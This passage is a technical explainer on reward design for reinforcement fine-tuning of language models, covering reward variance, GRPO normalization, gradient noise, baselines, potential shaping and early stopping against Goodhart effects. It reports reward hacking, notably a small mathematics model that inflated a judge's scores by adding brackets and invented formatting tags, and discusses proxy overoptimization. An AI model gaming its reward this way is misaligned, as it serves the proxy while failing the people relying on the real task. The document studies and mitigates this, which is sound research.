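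A perfectly accurate reward model always ranks answers as the true reward does, but it may rank policies differently. The simplest case of the theorem, the true reward divided by a large number, preserves both rankings but makes training very slow. A designer can fix that by multiplying the reward back up or raising the learning rate. Razin and colleagues also describe a case that uses the full range of rewards. In it, the reward model gives nearly equal rewards to all the answers that the starting policy is likely to produce, and a much higher reward to one that it hardly ever produces. Reward B is a mild example of this case.

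Their third theorem shows that the best reward for training can depend on the starting policy. They construct two rewards and two groups of starting policies that all have the same average true reward. The first reward trains one group quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly, and the second does the reverse.

The running example is similar. Suppose a stronger model initially gives poor answers 2% of the time, fair answers 90% and excellent answers 8%. The reward variance is then 0.060 under B, 0.024 under A and 0.017 under C, the reverse of the order for the original model. The variance under C is low because C mainly separates poor answers from the rest, and the stronger model rarely gives poor answers.

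### An accurate reward that trains slowly

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, using the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They also trained five proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled by ArmoRM. The proxies differed in the share of pairs that came from the starting policy rather than from UltraFeedback, a public collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the training prompts. This preserved the ranking of answers to each prompt but almost eliminated the differences between their scores on that half.

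They put all the rewards on a common scale by sampling 10 answers to each of 500 prompts and dividing each reward by its standard deviation over all 5,000 answers. The table shows the average reward variance within a prompt after this scaling, and accuracy on two sets of answers.

| Reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
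| Proxy, 100% own pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward | 0.256 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1 | 1 |

Because the total variance over all 5,000 answers is 1, each figure in the second column is the share of a reward's variation that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences in average score between prompts, which don't help the policy choose between answers. Only about a quarter of the true reward's variation was between answers to the same prompt, compared with 63% for the best proxy.

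Training used RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. It used a small KL penalty and ran for six epochs, which here meant three passes through the prompts. The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did.

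After one epoch, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the increase in whichever reward the policy was trained on, and at 0.83 with the increase in true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on UltraFeedback answers. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of the increase in true reward, with a correlation of 0.94. Variance helps predict how much the proxy reward will rise, while accuracy helps predict how much of that rise carries over to the true reward.

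These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, one of them deliberately extreme. The correlation between variance and the increase in true reward was also much weaker in other settings. It was 0.41 with Pythia-1B, 0.39 when another model served as the true reward, and 0.26 when the starting policy had already learned from the same collection of answers as the proxies. In that last setting, the proxies had similar variances, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The correlation between variance and the increase in training reward was stronger, at 0.66 or more in every setting.

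The compressed reward is also a rather artificial test. Multiplying half the prompts' rewards by 0.001 almost removes those prompts from training, and like any rescaling that differs between prompts, it can change the policy order. The experiment confirms that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee fast training, but it is weaker evidence of how often a reward model learned from people's preferences would be accurate but train a policy slowly. The comparison between the learned proxies and the uncompressed true reward is more informative on that question, because nobody lowered the true reward's variance on purpose.

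The proxies' early advantage did not last. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and sometimes fell (overoptimization). Policies trained on the accurate rewards also tended to reach a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

Razin and colleagues then trained several Pythia and Llama models on four publicly available reward models. As the third theorem suggests, the reward model that most improved the true reward depended on the starting model. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest reward variance for every starting model and produced the largest increases in its own score, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest increases in true reward.

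The proofs of the second and third theorems assume a separate adjustable score for each answer, as in the running example. All three theorems assume exact gradients and a very small learning rate. Real training uses sampled gradients and a network in which changing one answer's probability affects others. The experiments show that the relationship between variance and speed can still hold under these conditions, but they can't show how strong it will be for a new model.

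### Stalling at a mediocre answer

The running example also shows that initial reward variance alone is not enough to predict the outcome of a long training run. B has the lowest initial variance but reaches the excellent answer first. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) explain this in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* by examining which answers gain probability during training, and they classify errors in a proxy reward by their effect on the true reward.

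| Error in the proxy | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| High reward for a bad answer | Harmful: the proxy may rate the bad answer above the best one |
| Middling reward for a bad answer that starts out more likely than the best one | Harmful: training can stall at the bad answer |
| Wrong reward below the policy's initial average | Benign, unless the answer is actually the best |
| Wrong reward for a very unlikely answer | Benign within a fixed budget |
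| Low reward for a mediocre answer that starts out more likely than the best one | Beneficial: training avoids the stall |

The two benign cases follow from the softmax update. An answer whose reward is below the average has a negative advantage, and the advantage stays negative because exact training never lowers the average. An answer with a tiny probability gets a tiny update. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on sufficiently unlikely answers, the policies trained on them stay close for any chosen length of time. But the required probability shrinks exponentially as the training time grows, so the result doesn't guarantee that the policies would be close where training eventually ends.

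This makes the extreme scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem less worrying for short runs. Under the power-law reward, the initial pushes on all the answers scoring above 1,000 total only about 1.5 millionths. A neural network may still reach such answers, since it can learn a feature from common answers and extend it to rare ones.

Rating a mediocre answer too low helps because training can stall even on the true reward. The main theorem of Shang and colleagues covers a case with one best answer, one mediocre answer and a group of bad ones. If the best answer starts with probability p, training on the true reward takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) to get close to that answer. With a proxy that gives the mediocre answer the lowest reward, the time is at most proportional to 1/p. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p approaches zero.

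These exponents are close, so even at a p of one in a million, p^(−14/13) is only about three times 1/p. In the running example, the delay grows roughly as 1/p², faster than the theorem suggests. The theorem assumes that the starting policy gives the mediocre answer about nine times in ten, but training in the running example stalls even though the reference policy gives the fair answer only 39% of the time.

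In a simulation with five answers, Shang and colleagues set the rewards to 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for the other three. The mediocre answer started at a probability of 0.5 and the best at 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15. With these rewards, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre answer and stalled. When the mediocre answer's reward was −1 instead, the policy moved directly toward the best answer. The difference in training time between the two reward settings was larger when the best answer's initial probability was lower. The same pattern appeared when they estimated the gradient from sampled answers.

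Training is faster with the altered reward because the mediocre answer no longer gets the larger push. When the best answer starts with probability 0.05, the average true reward is 0, so the mediocre answer gets a push of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the best answer gets 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. With the altered reward, the average is −0.9, so the best answer gets 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and the mediocre answer gets −0.05. The altered reward is faster even though its initial variance is only 0.19, compared with 0.82 for the true reward. The stall happens because the variance collapses during training, as the policy comes to give one answer almost all the time.

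B has the same benefit and still ranks the fair answer above the poor one. If A is the true reward, B underrates the fair answer by 0.4, which shortens the time to reach the excellent answer from 740 units to 98. Giving the fair answer a reward of 0 would shorten it only a little more, to about 80. However, B makes slower progress at the start, so a designer with a budget of 10 units would do better with A or C.

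The theorem treats answers as unrelated, so raising the score of one has no direct effect on the score of another. Shang and colleagues also examine answers with shared features. If the features of the mediocre and best answers point in opposite directions, raising the mediocre answer's score lowers the best one's, and training may never reach the best answer. If the features are similar, progress on the mediocre answer carries over to the best one. When they are extremely similar, rewarding the mediocre answer may even be necessary. Whether an error is beneficial therefore depends on the model as well as the reward. (The classification is also the basis for a harm-aware measure of reward-model accuracy.)

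### When to give partial credit

A designer faces the same choice whenever an answer can be partly right. Suppose a task has two requirements. Giving half a point for each requirement met produces rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for meeting none, one or both, as in A. Rewarding only complete success produces 0, 0 and 1, which is close to B.

Shang and colleagues compared the two designs on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They added two instructions from IFBench, such as starting the response with a verb, to each of 4,000 prompts. Every prompt in a dataset had the same pair of instructions. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, using 96 answers per prompt.

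When one instruction was much easier for the model at the start, partial credit could lead it to learn only that one, while rewarding only complete success could lead it to learn both. When the two instructions were about equally easy at the start, both rewards tended to work. Experiments on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model gave similar results.

For some pairs with very different starting probabilities, however, the model quickly learned both instructions under partial credit. The all-or-nothing reward failed on some of these pairs, often because the model almost never followed both instructions at the start. In the main setting where partial credit stalled, the all-or-nothing reward succeeded in only about half the runs, and in the rest the model learned neither instruction. Shang and colleagues chose pairs to illustrate different behaviours, so the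 results don't show how common each one is.

So partial credit is the safer choice if a model that meets one requirement is useful. The all-or-nothing reward makes more sense if only complete success counts and the model already succeeds sometimes. A designer can also change the reward during training. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and others in which models that almost never succeeded at first did better when training began with partial credit and later switched to rewarding complete success.

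### Dividing rewards by their spread

Since scale affects speed, many training methods standardize rewards. Within each prompt's group of answers, GRPO computes the advantage as

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

A and D therefore give identical advantages. The division also removes differences in scale between groups. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that a group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 gets similar advantages to a group with rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, although the differences in quality are ten times as large in the first group.

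The relative spacing of the rewards remains. For a group with one answer of each kind, the standardized advantages are as follows.

| Reward | Poor | Fair | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or D | −1.22 | 0 | 1.22 |
| B | −0.82 | −0.59 | 1.41 |
| C | −1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |

In this group, training pushes the fair answer down under B and up under C.

With very large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes only the speed of training on a single prompt, because it multiplies the whole gradient by one positive number. The policy still follows the same path and passes through the same stalls, but it gets through them faster because the division enlarges the gradient most when the variance is low. In the running example, the time to reach a 90% probability of an excellent answer becomes about 18 units under B, 49 under A and 310 under C. The order is unchanged, but C now takes 17 times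 as long as B instead of more than 300 times.

Small groups can also remove the effect of reward spacing. If a group contains only poor and fair answers, its standardized advantages depend only on how many there are of each, so A, B, C and D all give the same values. At the start of the running example, 92% of groups of eight contain no excellent answer. Standardization therefore removes much of the early difference between the four rewards, including B's weaker push towards the fair answer. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in groups of two, standardization keeps only the sign of the difference between the two answers' rewards.

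With several prompts, the division also changes what training maximizes, because the standard deviation differs between prompts. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work this out for rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the reward's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). With large groups, training without the division raises the average of p over the problems, while training with it raises the average of 2 arcsin √p, which rises most steeply when p is near 0 or 1.

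Normalization within groups can reverse the order of two policies across problems, even though it preserves their order on each one. Suppose one policy solves the first of two problems 30% of the time and never solves the second, while another solves each of them 14% of the time. The first policy has the higher average success rate, 15% to 14%, but the second has the higher average of 2 arcsin √p, 0.77 to 0.58.

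The division can't help when all the answers in a group get the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in 66% of groups of eight. Using measured success rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would give no training signal. A method called DAPO discards such groups and samples others.

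Whether the division improves results seems to depend on the rewards and the model. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue that it gives each prompt its own step size. Their analysis assumes one correct answer per prompt. Under that assumption, the curvature of a prompt's objective is at most proportional to its reward variance, so larger steps are safe on prompts with low variance. In their experiments on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, normalizing each prompt separately did better than normalizing all prompts together or not normalizing. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when variances differed most between prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable.

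For rewards with many possible values, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* reports faster improvement and a higher peak reward without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the answers in a group are nearly equal in quality, this division can turn trivial differences in score into large advantages. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that it also amplifies the noise in sampled gradients on prompts with low reward variance.

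The division can also prevent a designer from limiting the influence of one part of a reward by scaling it down. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received a bonus based on how well they predicted their next observation, multiplied by an adjustable coefficient. As long as the bonus accounts for most of the spread in a group's rewards, the coefficient cancels in the division, so reducing it doesn't change the update. The coefficient starts to matter only when the spread of the scaled bonus is about as small as that of the rest of the reward, or as the small constant that GRPO adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

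## Noise in sampled gradients

The training times for the running example are for exact gradients, which average over every possible answer. A language model has far too many possible answers for that, so training algorithms estimate the gradient from a small sample. Two rewards with the same exact gradient can give estimates with very different amounts of noise.

### How a constant adds noise

The standard estimator, REINFORCE, draws an answer y from the policy and computes

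g = r(y) ∇ln π(y).

Since π(y)∇ln π(y) = ∇π(y), the average of g over answers is Σ r(y)∇π(y), which is ∇J, so the estimate is right on average. In a language model, an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ∇ln π(y) is a sum with one term per token (*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, 2026).

Adding a constant k to every reward adds k∇ln π(y) to the gradient estimate. This term averages to k∇Σπ(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. The k in J′ = cJ + k therefore doesn't affect the exact gradient, but the extra term is usually not zero in a single sample.

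Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, and its only parameter is the log odds of success. Then ∇ln π is 1 − p for a success and −p for a failure. The table compares two rewards that differ by a constant.

| Reward for success, failure | Estimate after success | Estimate after failure | Average | Variance at p = 0.9 | Variance at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 − p | 0 | p(1 − p) | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |
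| 0, −1 | 0 | p | p(1 − p) | 0.0729 | 0.0009 |

The variances are p(1 − p)³ and p³(1 − p). At p = 0.9, the first reward gives a push of 0.1 in nine samples out of ten, and the second gives a push of 0.9 in one sample out of ten. Averaging over N samples divides the variance by N, so the second reward needs 81 times as many samples for the same precision. (Reward variance, a different quantity, is 0.09 in all four cases.)

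### What a baseline removes

Most training methods subtract a baseline b from the reward r before multiplying by ∇ln π(y). As *ARCA* (2026) notes, this leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the sampled action. If b is the policy's average reward, adding k to every reward also adds k to b, so r − b stays the same. If b is fixed in advance, r − b changes by k.

Subtracting the average reward matters because a reward model trained on comparisons can have any constant added to its rewards. In the three-answer example, the variance of the gradient estimate under reward A, summed over the three answers' scores, is 0.058 at the reference policy. Adding 10 to every reward raises it to 52. Subtracting the average reward reduces it to 0.014 in both cases.

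Subtracting the average reward as a baseline can increase the variance of sampled gradients. With two answers and rewards of 1 and 0, the variance is p(1 − p)(1 − p − b)², where p is the probability of the answer with reward 1 and b is the baseline. The variance is zero at b = 1 − p, so at p = 0.9, a baseline of 0.1 makes every sample give the exact gradient, 0.09. Using the average reward, 0.9, as the baseline gives a variance of 0.0576, which is 64 times the variance without a baseline. In this example, subtracting the average reduces the variance only when p is below two thirds.

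In practice, training estimates the average reward from a group of answers to the same prompt. Unlike RLOO, GRPO includes the answer being scored in that average, so its baseline depends on the sampled action. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, this multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/N, where N is the group size (7/8 for a group of eight), without changing its direction.

A baseline can't remove noise that comes from chance events after the action. In the parcel example, giving a reward of 1 on delivery instead of a flat 0.9 for sending adds 0.09 to the variance of the reward for sending. S′-redistribution can therefore change the noise even when training uses a good baseline.

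Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the expected gradient unchanged only if the answers are sampled from the policy itself. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* describes training on answers from a second model used to find low-reward answers. When the baseline was the average reward of those answers, the policy learned to give answers that were bad but not the worst. For example, if the second model finds answers worth −10 and −8, the baseline is −9, and training raises the probability of the −8 answer. A baseline above −8 would lower the probability of both. The expected gradient therefore depends on the baseline in this setting, and adding a constant to the reward while keeping the baseline fixed would also change it.

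### Pushing down one wrong answer among many

Lowering the probability of a wrong answer raises the probability of the right one by the same amount when there are only two answers, but when there are many, a softmax policy shares the freed probability among all the remaining answers in proportion to their current probabilities. If the right answer has a probability of 0.1 and 900 wrong answers have 0.001 each, only about a tenth of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to the right one.

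This also reverses the noise comparison at p = 0.1. If every answer has its own adjustable score, the variances summed over all scores are as follows.

| Reward for success, failure | One wrong answer | 900 wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 0.146 | 0.073 |
| 0, −1 | 0.0018 | 0.90 |

With 900 wrong answers, the reward of 0 and −1 goes from 81 times quieter to 12 times noisier. Most of the added noise falls on the scores of the wrong answers, and the variance of the right answer's score is still 0.0009. A policy with a separate score for each answer could therefore still make steady progress. But in a neural network, answers share parameters, so lowering a wrong answer's score also changes the scores of right answers with similar text.

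### Replacing 0 and 1 with −1 and 0

Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this shift on real models in *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. They treated fine-tuning as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's reward. Their simplest setup used one mathematics problem and one sampled answer per round. The training signal was the reward itself, with no baseline subtracted.

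Hu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In about 200 rounds, it went from solving its training problem about 10% of the time to almost every time. Its accuracy on a separate set of problems rose from about 2% to 40%. When the researchers changed the rewards to 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, Llama and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model both failed to learn. The models' average training reward fluctuated near −1, so almost every answer was wrong, and accuracy on the separate problems fell in almost every run.

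The two-answer example doesn't explain this result, because in that example the rewards of 0 and −1 have the lower variance at a success rate of 10%. The example with many wrong answers fits better, since a language model can get a problem wrong in very many ways, but Hu and colleagues did not measure the variance of the gradient.

Details of the algorithm may also have contributed to the failure. It used GRPO's clipped objective, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001. The batch and mini-batch both contained one answer, so the clipping had no effect if the algorithm used each answer for only one update. The algorithm may also have averaged over an answer's tokens, as the original GRPO does, but this is unclear from the published formula. If it did, a constant reward of −1 would become −1 divided by the answer's length,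 which would change the expected gradient and favour longer answers. The failure might therefore not be due to noise alone.

Either way, the failure depended on the missing baseline. GRPO's standardized advantage is the same for rewards of 0 and 1 as for −1 and 0. Hu and colleagues trained models with this advantage on rewards of 0 and 1, and the models learned the training problem. Rewards of −1 and 0 would have produced identical updates.

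In that experiment, using the advantage also made training and test accuracy fluctuate more, as expected from the two-answer example once the success rate passes two thirds. But the advantage was more useful on problems that the untrained model solved less than 5% of the time. Without it, the models learned the training problem, but their accuracy on other problems eventually fell below where it started. With it, two Llama runs and three Qwen runs avoided this collapse.

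### Potential shaping as a baseline

Shifting the rewards from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 is a simple case of potential shaping, with a potential of 1 for the prompt and 0 for the end. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) prove that potential shaping acts as a baseline in policy gradients that credit each action with the discounted rewards after it. The shaping terms from step t onwards sum to −Φ(s_t), so shaping subtracts Φ(s_t) from the return that follows each action. The expected gradient stays the same, but its variance can rise or fall.

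In the one-step example, the variance rises if the potential is positive and more than twice every possible reward, but a much smaller potential can be enough. With two answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and p = 0.9, any potential above 0.2 raises the variance.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the variance may often rise when the potential is the optimal value function and the policy is still poor. In the examples above, the optimal value is 1. At p = 0.1, using it as the potential reduces the variance if there is one wrong answer and increases it if there are 900. Optimal values may therefore be a bad potential for a learner that samples its gradients, even though they are ideal for a planner that can't look far enough ahead.

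Their experiments don't test the effect on variance, because the potentials depended on actions as well as states. On a pole-balancing task, the potential was a bonus for actions that matched a good policy. The trained agent scored 9, compared with 500 when the bonus favoured a bad policy. This reversal happens because the cancellation subtracts each bonus from the return of the action that earned it, which changes the expected gradient itself.

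When the algorithm has a good baseline, shaping should make little difference. A critic trained on the shaped reward learns values that are lower by Φ(s), which cancels the potential. For a language model that gets one total reward per answer, shaping adds only a constant for each prompt, and subtracting the group average removes it.

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) provide evidence in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* that shaping can be harmless in practice. Their agents called noisy tools, each with a cost, to identify a hidden target and then gave an answer. They compared the agents with an exact planner in 1,024 situations where the best action differed from a one-step planner's choice.

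| Training reward | Agreement with the exact planner |
|---|---|
| Final outcome only | 88.7% |
| Final outcome plus potential shaping | 87.9% |
| Immediate progress only | 11.4% |

The first two figures differ by less than the variation between training runs. Wu and colleagues used PPO with a learned baseline, standardized advantages and 100,000 updates, so the baseline could cancel the potential and the noise could average out over many updates. We can't infer from this result what shaping would do without a baseline or with few updates.

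### Overoptimization and flat regions

Noise can slow or stop training, but it is less clear whether noise also affects how much true reward a policy loses by exploiting its proxy. It might do so by changing which solutions training finds. Noisy gradient steps may favour flat regions, where small changes to the parameters barely change the reward, and a proxy may be more accurate there.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) develop the second half of this argument. They assume that similar answers have similar true rewards, so if the proxy gives two similar answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. Suppose a tenth of the pairs that the policy produces are similar answers whose true rewards differ by at most 0.5 but whose proxy scores differ by more than 3. Their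 theorem then implies that the proxy's prediction loss on preferences is at least 0.022 nats above the lowest possible.

To connect this to flatness in the model's parameters, Ackermann and colleagues assume a smooth proxy and continuous actions drawn from a normal distribution. Text does not fit these assumptions. Their argument also covers only errors at sharp peaks, and they acknowledge that a proxy could be flat and wrong. In the running example, training on A stalls near the fair answer with almost no gradient, so a small gradient does not guarantee a good answer either.

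They propose maximizing J(π) − λ‖∇J(π)‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on the gradient's squared length. With exact gradients, adding a constant to the reward or applying potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best under this objective, because neither changes ∇J. The reward's scale does matter, because doubling the reward doubles J but quadruples the penalty. The penalty therefore becomes relatively stronger, whereas a KL penalty would become relatively weaker. With sampled gradients, the average squared length is ‖∇J‖² plus the variance of the estimate, so a penalty computed from samples penalizes noise as well as steepness.

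They compared the method with ordinary training on Qwen2.5 models. The first column below gives win rates for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward model. The others give accuracy on school mathematics problems after training with a small language model as the judge.

| Method | Win rate, 3B | Accuracy, 0.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
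| KL penalty | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the smaller mathematics model learned to raise the judge's scores by adding brackets and invented formatting tags. The gradient's length increased as this began. The results are good evidence that the method helps, although the mathematics runs used untuned penalty weights, and the gradient-penalty runs used a higher learning rate than the others.

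The evidence about flatness is less direct. In one run on a summarization task, the gradient, the sensitivity to random parameter changes and the reward model's loss all fell together after the proxy reward levelled off, but they may have had a common cause. The loss also depends on how hard the policy's answers are to compare, so it can fall without the reward model's scores becoming more accurate. In another test, a strong gradient penalty brought the loss below its initial value, which neither KL penalties nor resets of the reference policy did.

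These resets replace the reference policy with the current one every few hundred steps. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so k completed stages have the same exact solution as a single stage with a penalty weight of β/k. Yet a 1-billion-parameter model got clearly more true reward with resets than with the correspondingly weaker penalty, using the same proxy and reaching roughly equal proxy rewards. True reward therefore depended on the training path. Ackermann and colleagues conjecture that the resets helped by leading training to flatter regions, but the experiment doesn't rule out other effects of changing the reference.

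### Tests that vary the noise

A direct test would vary only the batch size (the number of answers per update), keep the proxy, penalty and number of updates fixed, and compare true reward at equal proxy reward. Ackermann and colleagues did not vary the batch size. Their closest experiment compares two ways of estimating the gradient penalty. Both take the difference between gradients at two nearby parameter settings and divide it by 0.001. Most of the noise cancels when both gradients use the same answers, but not when the second uses fresh ones. The table gives the results, with the noise calculated from their published code, assuming equal sample sizes and no gradient clipping.

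| Penalty strength | Noise variance with fresh answers, relative to an ordinary gradient | Win rate, same answers | Win rate, fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.58 | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 58.4% | 49.3% |
| 0.003 | 13 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.01 | 181 | 47.6% | 39.3% |

They attribute the worse results with fresh answers to higher variance. This explanation fits the first row, where fresh answers reduce the noise and do better. But the gap is largest in the second row, where the noise should be about normal, and the gap doesn't grow with the noise. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the pattern.

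Hu and colleagues increased the number of answers per round from one to four, keeping the reward fixed and using no baseline. This reduced the noise in each round, so Llama learned its training problem in about 100 rounds instead of 200, though it needed twice as many answers in total. Its accuracy on other problems was about the same. However, the reward was whether the answer was correct, so the model had no flawed proxy to exploit.

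Zhang and colleagues' runs with random noise in the reward used a flawed proxy, and true reward didn't collapse at any noise level. But the Rényi penalties in those runs may have hidden any harm from the noise.

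## Stopping before the proxy is maximized

If optimizing a proxy raises true reward at first and lowers it later, stopping training early can protect against the decline, but it is hard to know when to stop. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically when true reward can start to fall, and derives a stopping rule from that explanation.

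### A policy as a point

They replace each policy with its occupancy measure, which lists the policy's discounted visits to every pair of state and action:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t P(the policy takes action a in state s at step t).

If R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, then the policy's return is J(π) = Σ η(s, a)R(s, a). In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose a policy starts in state 1, steps left and then bumps into the wall forever. Its η is 1 for moving left in state 1 and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 for moving left in state 0. Under the reward shaped with Φ = −V, its return is 1 × 0.171 + 9 × 0.081 = 0.9, the same as before.

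With finitely many states and actions, the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and no dents. The polytope has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and each corner is the occupancy measure of a deterministic policy. Because J is linear on the polytope, the best policy for a reward is the one whose occupancy measure lies furthest in that reward's direction.

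### How true reward starts to fall

Suppose a task has two equally likely prompts with two possible answers each. Let x be the probability of giving the second answer to the first prompt, and y the same for the second prompt. The polytope is a square with x and y between 0 and 1, up to a uniform rescaling that preserves angles. Let the proxy return be 3x + y and the true return 3x − y, so they agree on which answer is better for the first prompt and disagree for the second. The directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 36.9° apart.

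Steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest per unit of distance. From the centre of the square, it goes through these points.

| Point (x, y) | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.67) | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 2 |

The path first runs straight along (3, 1), and both returns rise. Inside the polytope, this always happens when the two rewards are less than 90° apart. At x = 1 the path meets a side of the square and has to turn. From there, the proxy can rise only by increasing y, which lowers the true return.

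The true return can keep rising after optimization meets a face. For example, a true return of 1.8x + 2.6y is also 36.9° from the proxy, but on the other side, and it rises throughout, from 2.2 to 3.53 to 4.4. The true return can fall only if the angle between the rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face, which is 18.4° here. Small angles between rewards therefore make falls less likely.

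Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy never rises faster per unit of distance on a later stretch of the path than on an earlier one. If it did, a straight line to the end of the later stretch would have been steeper from the start, and the polytope is convex, so the path could have taken that line. As the slope drops, the path runs closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction, and a fall in true reward becomes more likely.

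### The stopping rule

Suppose a designer knows only that the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the least favourable true reward within the bound makes an angle φ + θ with the step. That reward falls if φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently if cos φ < sin θ. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ × ‖MR₁‖,

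where MR₁ is the proxy reward projected onto the polytope's directions and ‖MR₁‖ is its length. (The paper's pseudocode has this inequality reversed.)

In the square, sin 36.9° = 0.6 and the proxy's length is √10 ≈ 3.16, so the threshold is 1.90. The slope drops from 3.16 on the first stretch to 1 on the second, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops at (1, 0.67), just before the true return of 3x − y starts to fall. If the true return is 1.8x + 2.6y instead, the return at that point is 0.87 below the maximum of 4.4.

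As long as θ is an upper bound, no step the rule allows can lower the true return. If θ is too small, the rule may give no protection.

Karwowski and colleagues state a second guarantee, that the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return. This is true in the square but can fail in higher dimensions, where the first guarantee still holds. With three prompts, a proxy return of 3x + y + 0.9z and sin θ = 0.3, the rule stops at (1, 1, 0.95). Continuing to (1, 1, 1) would raise the worst-case gain since the start of training from 1.89 to 1.90, because the true reward that falls on this last stretch is not the one that had gained least.

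### How often true reward fell, and what stopping cost

The experiments tested the account on small tasks: grids up to 14 × 14, grids with a cliff, randomly generated tasks with up to 512 states, and trees. Each task had two random rewards, one of which served as the true reward. Blending the two in different proportions produced ten proxies. Optimization pressure was varied by changing the strength of an entropy bonus, or by choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal Q-values. Each point on a curve is therefore the exact solution to a softened problem, and these solutions are treated as an approximation to steepest ascent.

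True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 runs. The falls were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward, and slightly larger when the discount factor was closer to 1. The number of states made no significant difference. The 19.3% depends on how the rewards were sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail.

When given the correct angle, the stopping rule prevented every fall in true reward. The table shows how much true reward was lost by stopping early under the entropy bonus. The other method gave similar figures.

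| Task | Mean true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
| Grid with rewards at random | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random task | 10% | 0.1% |

In most of these runs, true reward would not have fallen, so stopping could only lower it. In the runs where it would have fallen, stopping broke even when the fall was about a fifth of the full range of true reward, though this estimate comes from a line that fits the data loosely. Stopping this way makes sense when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

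Outside small tasks, both inputs to the rule are hard to get. Occupancy measures can take many sample runs to estimate, and the estimates are noisy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a classifier to estimate occupancy ratios and builds a worst-case reward from them. *Correlated Proxies* penalizes a policy for moving its occupancy away from a base policy's, and finds that this can prevent reward hacking while true reward still rises.

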